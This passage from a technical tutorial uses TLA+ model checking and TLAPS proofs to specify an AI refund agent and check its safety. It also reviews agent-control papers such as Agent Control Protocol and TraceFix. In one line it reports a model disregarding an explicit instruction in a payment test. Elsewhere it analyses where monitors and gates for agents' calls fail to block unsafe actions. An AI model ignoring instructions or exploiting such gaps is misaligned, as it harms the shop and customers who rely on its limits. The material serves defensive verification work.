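*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the same prompt and available definitions always give the same output. That still assumes nothing about the quality of the answer, but it leaves out the model's randomness. The TLA+ version is safer for the refund agent because a real model may act differently when given the same context again after a failed call.

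Letting the agent choose freely produces some violations that look absurd, such as paying before checking. An engineer should still have a better reason for excluding such a run than her belief that no competent model would do that, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 disregarded an explicit instruction in Kamath and colleagues' PayPal test.

The manager, the bank and the network also take steps. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) model the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. They label every action as one the protocol prescribes, one its environment may take (such as an access token expiring), or one an attacker may take. A reader can then see whether a violating run needs an attacker. For the refund agent, `Revoke` belongs to the environment. Lamport points out that dividing `Next` into system and environment steps doesn't change what the formula means, so the labels only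 help the reader.

### How much happens in one step

Nothing else can happen in the middle of a step, so an engineer who decides what counts as one step also decides which interruptions to ignore. Lamport calls this choice the grain of atomicity. Engineers usually model sending a message as one step and its arrival as another, even though sending involves many smaller operations. Larger steps make a specification simpler, but they can hide important details.

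Lamport's test for whether the refund module could combine the check and the payment is based on whether actions commute. Two actions commute when they give the same result in either order, which is guaranteed if they change different variables and neither enables or disables the other. `Pay` and `Revoke` meet these conditions because `Pay` changes `paid` and depends on `checked`, while `Revoke` changes and depends on `approved`. The run "approve, check, revoke, pay" therefore ends in the same state as "approve, check, pay, revoke". In the second run, the payment comes right after the check, so the module can combine them.

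The engineer should keep the two steps separate unless the payment service looks up the approval and pays in one transaction that no withdrawal can interrupt. Merging them would exclude the first run, which breaks the shop's rule, and allow only the second, which keeps it. Lamport cautions that the rearranged run is not the same as the original, and that whether the difference matters depends on the purpose of the specification. It will usually matter when checking an ordering rule.

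Steps that are too small can cause false alarms. One of Zheng and Zhang's invariants requires at least as many audit records as messages in every reachable state. Suppose a TLA+ model represents sending a message as one step and writing its record as the next. The invariant is false between the two steps. If the real system can crash at that point, the violation is real, because the record may never be written. If the real system does both in a single step, the model is wrong. Zheng and Zhang use the label MODEL-FAIL for violations caused by an unsupported assumption in the model.

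### Crashes, retries and lost answers

An engineer models a crash as an action that erases what was in memory and keeps what was stored safely. In the refund module, suppose `checked` is in the agent's context, `approved` is in the shop's database and `paid` records what the bank has done:

```
Crash == /\ checked' = {}
         /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, paid>>
```

This crash is harmless because the agent just has to check again, but a crash during a payment is harder to handle. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes surroundings in which an agent's write may time out or fail, or another process may change the same data. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the bank has paid.

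The engineer has to divide the payment into at least three steps, because a model that treats it as one step can't represent a crash partway through. The harness writes "about to pay R17" in a log that survives crashes, the bank moves the money, and the harness writes "paid R17". The harness can crash between the two log entries, either before or after the bank moves the money. The log is the same in both cases, so a recovery program that reads only the log must do the same thing in both. Paying again would give some customers their money twice, but not paying would leave others without it. Better harness code can't solve this unless the bank either ignores a second payment with the same refund number or can report whether it has paid R17. In the model, the first solution is a guard on the bank's action.

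In *Review request*, a message to the TLA+ mailing list about recovery in long-running agents, Saeed Farrokhi asks how best to model this gap between a durable internal event and an irrevocable external effect. The obvious way is to make them separate actions, with a possible crash between them. Farrokhi also wants recovery never to erase an externally acknowledged effect. For the refund agent, that is another action property, `[][paid \subseteq paid']_vars`, which lets `paid` grow but never shrink. If the shop recovers the money from a mistaken refund, the model should record that as a new action instead of removing R17 from `paid`. Farrokhi's model also has to prevent two restored copies of the same agent from acting at once. This matters for refunds too, because each copy could check R17 and then pay it.

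### Fairness, and when not to require progress

An agent that does nothing satisfies `Spec`. To require progress, an engineer adds a fairness condition, which says that an action can't remain possible for ever without happening. There are two standard kinds:

```
WF_v(A)  ==  []([]ENABLED <<A>>_v => <><<A>>_v)
SF_v(A)  ==  []<>ENABLED <<A>>_v => []<><<A>>_v
```

Here `<>` means "eventually", and `<<A>>_v` is an A step that changes v. Under weak fairness (`WF`), if A becomes enabled and stays enabled, an A step eventually happens. Under strong fairness (`SF`), an A step eventually happens if A keeps becoming enabled, even if it is disabled in between. Suppose the payment service goes offline every night, and the agent can pay only while the service is up. Weak fairness allows the agent never to pay, because each outage disables payment, but strong fairness requires it to pay eventually. Lamport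 advises using strong fairness only where a specification needs it, since it can be harder to implement.

Many TLA+ specifications end with `WF_vars(Next)`, which keeps the system moving as long as any step is possible. This would be a serious mistake in the original refund module, where every step that changes anything adds a refund to one of the three sets, and such a step is possible until all the sets are full. If the number of requests is finite, the condition therefore requires the agent to approve and pay every request, including the fraudulent ones.

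Assuming fairness for an action the language model chooses means assuming something about the model's judgement. A safety property doesn't need such an assumption, but a guarantee that the agent will finish its work usually does. Lamport's specification of a computer memory suggests which actions should be assumed fair. It requires the memory to answer every request, but it doesn't require the processors to make any. Similarly, the refund system's specification should assume fairness for the machinery, such as the bank's handling of payments it has accepted, but not for the model's own calls.

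Some progress requirements are wrong regardless of who has to meet them. One example is "Every approved refund is eventually paid", which can be written with TLA+'s "leads to" operator as `(r \in approved) ~> (r \in paid)`. Suppose the payment tool looks up the approval at the moment of payment, and the manager withdraws R17's approval before the agent pays. The requirement still applies, and the only way to meet it is to approve R17 again, against the manager's decision. If the module lets the agent approve each request only once, no behaviour in which the manager withdraws an approval before the refund is paid can satisfy the requirement. Adding the requirement to the specification therefore rules out such withdrawals.

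A specification is "machine closed" if its progress condition doesn't rule out any steps. Lamport recommends building progress conditions from fairness of the actions in `Next`, because this guarantees machine closure. The shop actually wants every approved refund to be eventually paid or withdrawn, which is written `(r \in approved) ~> (r \in paid \/ r \notin approved)`. Even that may be too strong for an agent that should be free to stop and ask a person.

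### PlusCal

Engineers who would rather write something that looks like a program can use PlusCal, another language by Lamport. The engineer writes the algorithm in a comment inside a TLA+ module, and a translator produces the variables, `Init` and `Next`. PlusCal has assignments and loops, along with `await` for guards and `either … or` for free choices. Labels set the grain of atomicity, because everything between one label and the next happens in a single step:

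```
CheckIt:  await r \in approved;
PayIt:    paid := paid \cup {r};
```

The `PayIt:` label makes the check and the payment separate steps, so a manager can withdraw the approval between them. Without it, the two lines would form one step. The label makes the division into steps explicit, a decision that is easy to overlook in plain TLA+.

A PlusCal program reads like a script, which is a drawback for describing agents. These two lines describe an agent that always checks before it pays, but a language model might not. To leave the agent's choice of call open, the engineer has to put all the possible calls inside a loop with `either … or`. PlusCal suits the harness, the gate and the bank better because they follow scripts.

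### From "pay only what is approved" to separate steps

The shop's manager doesn't care about the checking tool. Her rule fits in a smaller module, `PayApproved`, which has only the variables `approved` and `paid`. Its `Approve(r)` adds r to the approved set, and its payment action tests the approval directly:

```
Pay(r) == /\ r \in approved
          /\ paid' = paid \cup {r}
          /\ UNCHANGED approved
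```

The original `Refund` module, without `Revoke`, is a more detailed design for the same job. The claim that it does the job correctly takes two lines, added to `Refund`:

```
Rule == INSTANCE PayApproved
THEOREM Spec => Rule!Spec
```

The first line imports the manager's smaller module and matches up the names that both modules use. The second states that every behaviour of the detailed design is also a behaviour that the smaller module allows, a relation called refinement. As Lamport and Merz put it, "in TLA+, implementation is implication". If the theorem is true, any property of `approved` and `paid` that holds in every behaviour of the smaller module also holds in every behaviour of the detailed design.

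Comparing the two modules one step at a time shows why this is true. They have the same approval step. A check changes neither `approved` nor `paid`, so it is a stuttering step in the small module. TLA+ specifications must allow stuttering for a design to add steps to a simpler one. The payment steps differ because `Refund` tests whether r is in `checked`, while `PayApproved` tests whether it is in `approved`. The invariant `checked ⊆ approved` ensures that any refund that passes the first test also passes the second. It holds because only `Check` adds to `checked`, it adds only approved refunds, and approvals are never removed. Once both modules include `Revoke`, approvals can be removed and the argument fails at the payment step.

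Two modules may store the same information differently. For example, the detailed design might keep a journal of approvals and withdrawals instead of a set. The engineer then writes an expression, called a refinement mapping, that computes the approved set from the journal, and puts it after `WITH` in the `INSTANCE` line. The mapping can't recover information that the detailed design has discarded, such as an approval that the shop deletes after payment to save space. Lamport and Merz meet the same problem with two specifications of a server that tells a user whether each number she enters is the largest or smallest so far. The first specification stores every number, while the second stores only the largest and smallest. To map the second to the first, they add a history variable to the second that collects all the numbers.

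## Running a model checker and reading the result

An engineer can compare the steps of a module as small as `Refund` by hand, but in a design with thirty actions she could easily miss a failure like the one `Revoke` causes. A model checker searches for failures automatically. TLA+ has two, TLC and Apalache, which search in different ways.

### How TLC enumerates states

TLC is the older of the two. When Yu, Manolios and Lamport, in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (1999), introduced it, engineers had already used it to find errors in the cache protocol of a new Compaq multiprocessor. TLC needs a module and a short configuration file, which names the specification, gives every constant a value and lists the properties to check:

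```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT Refunds = {R17, R18}
INVARIANT PaidIsApproved
```

This file produces a model with exactly two refunds.

Lamport's *Specifying Systems* (2002) describes how TLC searches for violations. TLC keeps a graph of the states it has found and a queue of the states it hasn't explored. It puts the initial states in both, then takes the first state from the queue and evaluates `Next` to find every state one step away. It checks the properties on each of these states and adds any new state to the graph and to the back of the queue. The search stops when TLC finds a violation or the queue is empty. Because new states go to the back of the queue, the search is breadth-first, and TLC explores every state one step from the start before any state two steps away.

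Suppose R17 is the only refund. At the start, the agent can only approve it. The agent can then approve R17 again, which leads back to the same state, or check it. After the check, the agent can also pay. After the payment, every step leads back to the same state, so the queue is empty. TLC has found four states, in which R17 is untouched, approved, checked or paid.

Each of the two refunds can be in any of four states independently of the other, so the model has 4 × 4 = 16 distinct states. TLC should report no error, 73 states generated, 16 distinct states and 0 states left on the queue. The 73 includes repeats of the same state, and the empty queue shows that the search finished.

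`Revoke` adds two states for each refund, because a checked or paid refund may no longer have an approval. The totals grow quickly:

| Refunds | Without `Revoke` | With `Revoke` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 60,466,176 |

The time per state varies widely. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project on coordinating several agents, checked 7.7 million states in 45 seconds using 12 threads. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), which describes a gate for agents' calls, took 47 and a half minutes to check 3.1 million states, using one thread and also checking liveness properties. The largest model in the table would take about six minutes at the first speed and about fifteen hours at the second.

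You can shrink the search by declaring the refunds interchangeable in TLC. TLC then treats "R17 paid, R18 untouched" and "R18 paid, R17 untouched" as one state, which reduces the 7,776 states for five refunds to 252. Lamport warns that this can give wrong answers for liveness properties. It also works only if the specification and properties treat every refund alike.

The shop has little reason to check ten refunds anyway. Each action in the module reads and changes the record of a single refund, so checking a third refund would reveal nothing new. Additional refunds would matter under a rule such as "at most three payments a day", because a violation needs a fourth payment.

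### How Apalache uses a constraint solver

Apalache describes all runs of a given length as one set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any run violates the property. *Model Checkers*, a page in the documentation for Quint, another specification language, illustrates this with a number x that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step. To test the claim that x never equals 2, Apalache writes x0 = 0, x1 = x0 + 1, x2 = x1 + 1 and x2 = 2. It passes these constraints to Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. Z3 finds values that satisfy all four, and those values are the counterexample.

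The general form, in Apalache's *Running the Tool*, covers every run of up to k steps:

`Init(s0) ∧ Next(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ Next(s(k−1),sk) ∧ (¬Inv(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬Inv(sk))`

The engineer chooses the step limit k, which is 10 by default. With a limit of one step, Apalache would find no violation of the claim about x. In the refund module with `Revoke`, every state of a two-refund model is at most eight steps from the start, so a run with the default limit reaches them all. With three refunds, some states are twelve steps away, and the same limit does not reach them. TLC has no such limit, provided the number of states is finite.

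Apalache handles large ranges of values better than TLC. If a refund could be any amount from a penny to £10,000, TLC would try a million amounts one by one, while Apalache can treat the amount as an unknown number.

Apalache can also check runs of unlimited length by testing whether a proposed invariant is true in every initial state and whether every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that does. If it passes both tests, it is an inductive invariant and no run can break it. According to the *TLA+ Tools* page, this method requires all data structures to be finite, so it still doesn't cover an unlimited number of refunds. A true invariant can also fail the second test, because the step may start from a state that the system never reaches. Finding a condition that passes both tests is also the main work of a mechanised proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues,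 2026) gives AI agents both checkers while they write such proofs, so that they can discard wrong guesses quickly.

For liveness, TLC is the safer choice. tlapl.us' *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker* describes Apalache's liveness checking as experimental.

### A counterexample and its repair

To check the version of the module with `Revoke`, the engineer replaces the `INVARIANT` line with `PROPERTY PayOnlyApproved`. This is the property that allows a new payment only if the refund is approved when the payment step begins. TLC finds a violation and prints the run that leads to it:

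| State | Step that produced it | `approved` | `checked` | `paid` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | {} | {} | {} |
| 2 | Approve R17 | {R17} | {} | {} |
| 3 | Check R17 | {R17} | {R17} | {} |
| 4 | Revoke R17 | {} | {R17} | {} |
| 5 | Pay R17 | {} | {R17} | {R17} |

No shorter run breaks the rule, because a payment needs a check, a check needs an approval, and the approval has to disappear between the check and the payment. A breadth-first search finds a shortest violation first, although Lamport notes that TLC may occasionally print a longer one when it uses several threads. A short trace is easier to diagnose because every step in it contributes to the violation.

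Here the last step is the one that should have been impossible. `Pay` relies on an answer that was correct when the agent received it and is now out of date. Replaying the four steps against the shop's real software would show whether it has the same fault. The obvious repair is to test the approval inside the payment step:

```
Pay(r) == /\ r \in checked
          /\ r \in approved
          /\ paid' = paid \cup {r}
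          /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, checked>>
```

TLC now finds no violation. The change removed only the step from state 4 to state 5. TLC still finds 36 states for two refunds, because the system can legitimately reach state 5 when a manager withdraws an approval after the payment.

The property now holds almost by definition. The hard part is now writing the code, because the real system must look up the approval and commit the payment as one step. A single transaction can do this if the shop's database holds both approvals and payments, and if withdrawing an approval has to wait for the same record. Telling the agent to call the checking tool again just before it pays would not be enough, because the approval could still be withdrawn between the second check and the payment.

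If an outside bank moves the money, the shop's database transaction can't include the transfer. The shop could instead reserve the approval. A single step checks that R17 is still approved and marks it as "being paid", and `Revoke` refuses to act on any refund with that mark. This design needs its own check, because if the harness crashes after setting the mark, the manager can't withdraw the approval until someone clears the mark.

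### When a pass is misleading

Lamport advises engineers to be suspicious when TLC finds no error. Four mistakes are worth testing for.

A module may pass only because its bounds are too small to expose an error. Suppose the engineer writes `approved # {}` as the guard of `Check` when she meant `r \in approved`, so that approving any refund allows every refund to be checked. With one refund, the original module passes, because the only possible approval is the right one. With two refunds, TLC finds the run "approve R18, check R17, pay R17". To test for this, she can raise each bound separately and rerun the checker. She can also plant an error that only a larger model could reveal and confirm that TLC finds it there.

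The rule may hold because the guarded action never happens. If she forgets to include `Check` in `Next`, the agent can never pay, so `PaidIsApproved` is true. One clue is that TLC finds 4 states for two refunds instead of 16. TLC's coverage option also shows how often the search used each part of each action, so a count of 0 for `Pay` would reveal the mistake. A more direct test is to check an invariant that should fail, such as `paid = {}`. TLC should find the counterexample "approve, check, pay". If it finds none, the agent never pays in the model.

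She should then remove the guard `r \in checked` from `Pay` as a test. TLC should report a violation in which the first step is a payment. If TLC still finds no error, the property is too weak or the configuration file doesn't list it.

The model may also assume a more favorable environment than the real one. The first version of `Refund` passed because it left out the manager. A less obvious example is a `Revoke` action that removes R17 from `checked` as well as from `approved`. TLC then finds no violation even without the repair to `Pay`. But if `checked` represents what the agent has read, withdrawing approval doesn't erase that from the agent's context. This version is correct only if a gate keeps the list of checked refunds and clears the entry when approval is withdrawn.

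To test for this, the engineer lists everyone and everything besides the agent that can change the state, and gives each of them actions with as few guards as possible. She then removes the remaining guards one by one. If removing a guard produces a violation, the pass depended on that guard, and she has to find out what enforces it in the real shop.

The last mistake is adding a constraint that removes the bad runs. Engineers use constraints to keep a model finite, for example by limiting the length of a queue. TLC checks a state that breaks the constraint but doesn't explore its successors. Suppose someone adds `checked \subseteq approved` as a constraint because it looks like a harmless consistency condition. State 4 in the counterexample breaks it, so TLC never takes the step to state 5, and the faulty module passes.

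Checking the constraint as an invariant shows whether it cuts any run short. Here TLC would report "approve, check, revoke", which ends where the constraint stopped the run. Xia and colleagues make their limits on message queues invariants, so TLC reports any run that would exceed a limit.

Constraints can also hide liveness violations. In Lamport's example, a counter starts at 0 and must keep increasing by 2, and the false property being checked is that it eventually equals 1. A constraint that stops the counter at 100, for example, prevents it from increasing forever. No run in the model then meets the fairness condition, so TLC can't find a counterexample. Checking a liveness property known to be false, and confirming that TLC reports a violation, can reveal this problem too.

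### Reading a published "no error found"

Fernandez's paper on the Agent Control Protocol is good practice for reading such results because it gives the model, the bounds and the details of each run. The protocol scores the risk of each call an agent proposes, then approves it, denies it or holds it for a later decision. It is promoted mainly for its memory of past calls, which means repeated calls can raise the score. The basic TLA+ model has two agents, four capabilities (such as "read" and "financial"), three types of resource and a ledger of at most five decisions. TLC found no error in this model.

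There are 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible ledger entries, so the model has 8,308,825 possible ledgers of up to five entries. In this model, the score depends only on the capability and the resource, and the decision depends only on the score, so the search repeats the same twelve calculations millions of times. One property requires every approved call to score 39 or less, and the model approves only calls that score below 40. Checking this property would catch a mistyped threshold, but no sequence of calls could violate it. Another property requires the same capability and resource to always get the same score, which Fernandez says "holds by construction".

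The ledger limit is a guard on the model's only action, so the model has no next step after the fifth entry. TLC normally reports such a state as a deadlock, so a pass also means that deadlock checking was turned off.

A larger model includes the memory. It has one agent, three capabilities, two types of resource and up to seven ledger entries, and it denies further calls once the agent has made four. TLC found 3,147,864 distinct states, left none on the queue, and reported no violation of eleven invariants and four temporal properties. This result is more informative because decisions now depend on earlier calls, so a mistake in counting them could change a decision.

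When Fernandez added a second agent and limited the ledger to six entries, TLC reported a liveness violation but ran out of memory before printing the counterexample. He attributes the violation to the limit, because the agents can fill the ledger with three calls each, and then neither can reach the fourth call that leads to a denial. The arithmetic supports this explanation, but it is still an inference without the counterexample.

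He then raised the limit to eleven entries and checked only safety. TLC explored 4,294,930,695 distinct states in 10.5 hours without finding a violation, then stopped because the disk was full. The search didn't finish, although the paper's abstract says it verified two-agent safety. Breadth-first search examines short runs first, so the unexplored part contains the longest ones, which were the reason for raising the limit.

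In a run of that size, TLC may also skip states it has not checked. To save memory, it stores a 64-bit number, called a fingerprint, for each state. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already seen. The more optimistic of TLC's two estimates puts the chance of at least one such collision in this run at about 8 per cent.

The model also leaves out some of the inputs to the real risk score, including the context of the call. Fernandez acknowledges this, and in his appendix he deliberately avoids the phrase "formally verified" and describes the work as model checking of selected properties within bounds, although his list of contributions uses the heading "Formal verification". TLC found no violation, but only in a simplified model of one agent making at most seven requests.

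### TraceFix: repairing protocols from counterexamples

A language model can also use a counterexample. In TraceFix, Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of a multi-agent task and lists the agents, the locks on shared resources and the message channels. It then writes each agent's part in PlusCal, using `either … or` wherever the agent has a choice. TLC checks four main properties: the agents never reach a state where none of them can act (deadlock); no two agents hold the same lock; no agent finishes while holding a lock; and no message remains unread when all the agents have finished. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the trace and edits the PlusCal code, and TLC checks it again.

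Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks of their own design, with three to seven agents each. Thirty protocols (62.5 per cent) passed on the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed first time, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did. The final models ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and TLC checked each in under 60 seconds. The three slowest models to check were all among the five largest, although Xia and colleagues say that checking time doesn't track the number of states.

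Of the 29 repairs, 20 addressed deadlocks and one addressed an unread message. The other eight had no counterexample to guide them, because TLC had run out of time or the PlusCal code had a syntax error. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed on the first attempt, so the messages caused the difficulty.

One deadlock took 97 steps to appear in a system of seven agents writing a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. The analyst answered one request from each researcher and then finished. But the reviewer could ask a researcher to revise a section, and the researcher would then ask the analyst for new figures. With the analyst gone, the researcher waited for the figures, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The first repair kept the analyst running until every researcher had reported being done, and a second fixed a similar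 fault in the reviewer.

Xia and colleagues tested whether this helps real agents by putting the finished protocols into the agents' prompts and running the agents on simulated versions of the tasks. They compared four ways of coordinating the agents, using two small OpenAI models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for 3,456 runs in all. The table shows the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row. In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress.

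| How the agents coordinated | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Tool calls blocked by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompts, plus a monitor for channels and locks | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Protocol in prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
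| A shared chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but often left work unfinished because it couldn't adapt when an ordinary tool failed. With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, the share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points on average for the monitored and mediated agents, and by 30 to 36 points for the other two groups. Xia and colleagues describe the smaller drop as a benefit of the verified protocol. But the prompt-only agents also had prompts based on the protocol, so their larger drop is better evidence about enforcement at run time than about model checking.

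In a smaller experiment, Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of checking by comparing, for 15 tasks, a protocol that had failed TLC with one that had passed, using the same monitor for both. Over 270 runs, 135 in each group, the rate of deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1 per cent (about 42 runs) to 14.1 per cent (about 19). The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 per cent. The difference was greatest when the researchers injected faults, which is plausible because faults lead to retries and unusual orderings that TLC explores but ordinary runs rarely reach. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the results are direct evidence that repairing a model can improve the behaviour of agents that follow it.

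Nineteen runs still got stuck while using protocols in which TLC had found no deadlock. One reason is that the agents learn the order of the steps only from their prompts. The monitor checks that a message uses a permitted channel and label, but lets an agent send it at the wrong time. It doesn't restrict ordinary tools, so it would let the refund agent pay before approval. Another reason is that TLC checked no liveness properties, so a protocol could pass and still allow a livelock. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, which a requirement to finish would rule out.

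The four properties also don't require the agents to do any work, so a protocol in which every agent stopped immediately would satisfy them all. The agents met enough objectives that this doesn't seem to have happened, but some repairs removed part of the task. When TLC ran out of time on hard tasks, the repairs lowered the limit on queued messages or simplified the retries in the model, while the simulated task kept the full retries. In the paired experiment, one task of this kind showed no benefit from the checked protocol and another showed only a moderate benefit. Xia and colleagues later rechecked five of the hard protocols with queue limits of 3, 5 and 7, and four passed every time. The fifth timed out after five minutes even at the default queue limit of 3, so its original pass in under a minute presumably came from a smaller or simpler model.

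## From a checked specification to a mechanised proof

TLC checked the original refund module with two refunds. The claim that a third would reveal nothing new relied on an informal argument that each action reads and changes the record of a single refund. A mechanised proof of `Spec => []PaidIsApproved` covers every possible set of refund requests, even an infinite one, and a program checks each step.

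Both results apply only to the module. If the shop's real payment tool skips the test that `Pay(r)` assumes, the shop can pay unapproved refunds even though the theorem is true.

### A violation that needed two routers

Model checking misses a violation that needs more participants than the checked model contains. Cheng and colleagues, who collected TLA+ specifications of real systems as material for proofs, give an example from the database MongoDB. Clients reach a large MongoDB database through routers, which pass each request to the servers holding the data. The specification was supposed to guarantee snapshot isolation, which means that everything a transaction reads comes from the database as it stood at one moment.

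The specification wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers with different read timestamps. The transaction could then read one record as of ten o'clock and another as of five past ten. The existing model check used a single router, so it missed the violation. An AI agent found it while Cheng and colleagues were preparing the specifications for proof.

The error was in the specification, and Cheng and colleagues don't report that the database itself ever behaved this way. A model check with two routers could also have exposed the error, but someone would have had to think of running one. A proof has to hold for any set of routers, including a set of two, so nobody has to guess how many to check.

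### Why the refund rule is not inductive

When the number of states has no limit, a proof can't check them one by one, so it relies on an inductive invariant. This is a property that is true at the start and is preserved by every step from a state that satisfies it.

`PaidIsApproved`, which states that `paid ⊆ approved`, is true at the start because all the sets are empty. But it fails the test for steps, as this state shows:

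`approved = {}, checked = {R17}, paid = {}`

Nobody has received any money, so `paid ⊆ approved` is true. R17 is in `checked`, so the agent can pay it. After the payment, R17 is in `paid` but not in `approved`, so the rule is false.

The agent can never reach this state in the original module, because `Check` adds only approved refunds and no action removes an approval. But the test for steps covers every state in which `paid ⊆ approved`, reachable or not, so the rule is too weak to serve as its own proof. Like this rule, the invariants that engineers want to check usually aren't inductive, according to Surfing Complexity's blog post *Inductive invariants* (2018).

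The solution is to prove a stronger condition that includes the rule. The troublesome state has a checked refund without an approval, so the engineer adds a condition that excludes it:

```
Inv == /\ checked \subseteq approved
       /\ paid \subseteq approved
```

She then goes through the start and every kind of step:

| Case | What changes | Why `Inv` is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | All three sets are empty. |
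| `Approve(r)` | `approved` gains r | The other two sets stay the same, and the set that contains them grows. |
| `Check(r)` | `checked` gains r | The guard requires r to be in `approved` already. |
| `Pay(r)` | `paid` gains r | The guard requires r to be in `checked`, and `Inv` was true before the step, so r is in `approved`. |
| Stuttering step | nothing | `Inv` was true before the step. |

Only the payment case needs the added condition. The argument holds for any number of refunds because no step uses that number.

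An inductive invariant can allow states that the agent never reaches. With one refund, `Inv` allows five states, but the agent can reach only four. In the fifth, R17 has been approved and paid but never checked. This state doesn't break the induction, because every step from it also leads to a state that satisfies `Inv`.

### Finding the missing condition

For `Refund`, one failed attempt shows what to add. In larger systems, finding the inductive invariant is the hardest part of the proof, as Surfing Complexity also says. A model checker can help. Cheng and colleagues advise using the proposed invariant as the initial condition, so that the checker starts from every state that satisfies it:

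```
TryInit == /\ approved \in SUBSET Refunds
           /\ checked \in SUBSET Refunds
           /\ paid \in SUBSET Refunds
           /\ PaidIsApproved
TrySpec == TryInit /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`SUBSET Refunds` is the set of all subsets of `Refunds`, which gives TLC a finite list of starting states. With R17 as the only refund, there are six starting states. TLC should report that a single payment breaks the rule when R17 starts out checked but not approved. If the engineer replaces `PaidIsApproved` with `Inv` in both `TryInit` and the configuration file, TLC should start from five states and find no violation. This is still a bounded check, but it can keep her from trying to prove something false.

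The missing condition often states what permitted the system to act. Cheng and colleagues give an example from etcd, a data store whose servers elect a leader using a protocol called Raft. The property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same numbered term. The inductive invariant adds that every leader has votes from a quorum and that each voter supports at most one candidate per term. Any two quorums share at least one voter, so two leaders in the same term would both need that voter's support, which the invariant rules out. These conditions on votes serve the same purpose as `checked ⊆ approved`.

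The choice of invariant can matter more than the amount of work. Cheng and colleagues asked AI models to prove two properties about leaders in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. GPT-5.6 Terra developed many invariants about queued messages, the origins of transactions and synchronisation, and wrote roughly 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs, but proved neither property. GPT-6 Astra instead treated both recorded votes and certain acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader. It showed that every action preserves these claims, and proved both properties.

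### The proof in TLAPS

Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues (2012), in *TLA+ Proofs*, describe the TLA+ Proof System, or TLAPS, which checks proofs written in TLA+ itself. The engineer can put the refund proof in a separate module, so that a reader can see that the proof hasn't altered the specification:

```
------------- MODULE RefundProof -------------
EXTENDS Refund, TLAPS

Inv == /\ checked \subseteq approved
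       /\ paid \subseteq approved

THEOREM Spec => []PaidIsApproved
<1>1. Init => Inv
      BY DEF Init, Inv
<1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
  <2>1. ASSUME Inv, NEW r \in Refunds, Approve(r)
        PROVE  Inv'
        BY <2>1 DEF Inv, Approve
  <2>2. ASSUME Inv, NEW r \in Refunds, Check(r)
        PROVE  Inv'
        BY <2>2 DEF Inv, Check
  <2>3. ASSUME Inv, NEW r \in Refunds, Pay(r)
        PROVE  Inv'
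        BY <2>3 DEF Inv, Pay
  <2>4. ASSUME Inv, UNCHANGED vars
        PROVE  Inv'
        BY <2>4 DEF Inv, vars
  <2>5. QED
        BY <2>1, <2>2, <2>3, <2>4 DEF Next
<1>3. Inv => PaidIsApproved
      BY DEF Inv, PaidIsApproved
<1>4. QED
      BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
==============================================
```

The number in angle brackets gives a step's level. The steps marked `<2>` together prove step `<1>2`, and they correspond to the action rows in the table above. `Inv'` is `Inv` with every variable primed, so it describes the next state. `NEW r \in Refunds` introduces an arbitrary refund, so the proof covers every refund. `QED` stands for the goal of the current level.

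Each `BY` line produces a proof obligation, which is a claim that TLAPS must show to follow from the facts and definitions on that line. Definitions that the line doesn't list stay closed, which keeps the problem small. For the payment step, the obligation expands to this:

```
given   checked \subseteq approved,   paid \subseteq approved,
        r \in checked,                paid' = paid \cup {r},
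        approved' = approved,         checked' = checked
show    checked' \subseteq approved'  and  paid' \subseteq approved'
```

This is an ordinary problem about sets. It no longer involves time, because the solver can treat `paid` and `paid'` as two unrelated names.

TLAPS sends the obligations to other programs, called back ends. By default, these are SMT solvers such as Z3, which Apalache also uses; Zenon, an automatic theorem prover; and Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant. None of them can handle temporal logic, according to *Hierarchical proofs*, a page of the official TLAPS tutorial. The last step of the refund proof needs temporal logic because its conclusion contains "always". Listing `PTL` among the facts sends that step to LS4, a prover for propositional temporal logic.

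LS4 needs only the facts that connect `Init`, `Inv` and `PaidIsApproved`, not their definitions. The first state satisfies `Init`, so it satisfies `Inv`. Every step preserves `Inv`, so every later state satisfies it too. `Inv` implies `PaidIsApproved`, which therefore holds in every state. This is valid because the engineer proved the earlier steps for arbitrary states. If her proof of `<1>2` had relied on `Init`, it would have covered only the first step of a run. Surfing Complexity's outline of such a proof leaves out `PTL`, so anyone who copies it will have to add it.

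Many proofs also need a type invariant, which states what kind of value each variable holds. TLA+ has no built-in types, so a solver can't assume that a variable called `count` holds a number. The refund proof needs no type invariant because it uses only sets. If the shop counted payments, the engineer would first prove that the counts are always natural numbers and then use that in the main proof. *TLAPS Tutorial* (Jael K., Tom R. and Tomer L., 2014) uses this structure for an algorithm that detects when a distributed computation has finished.

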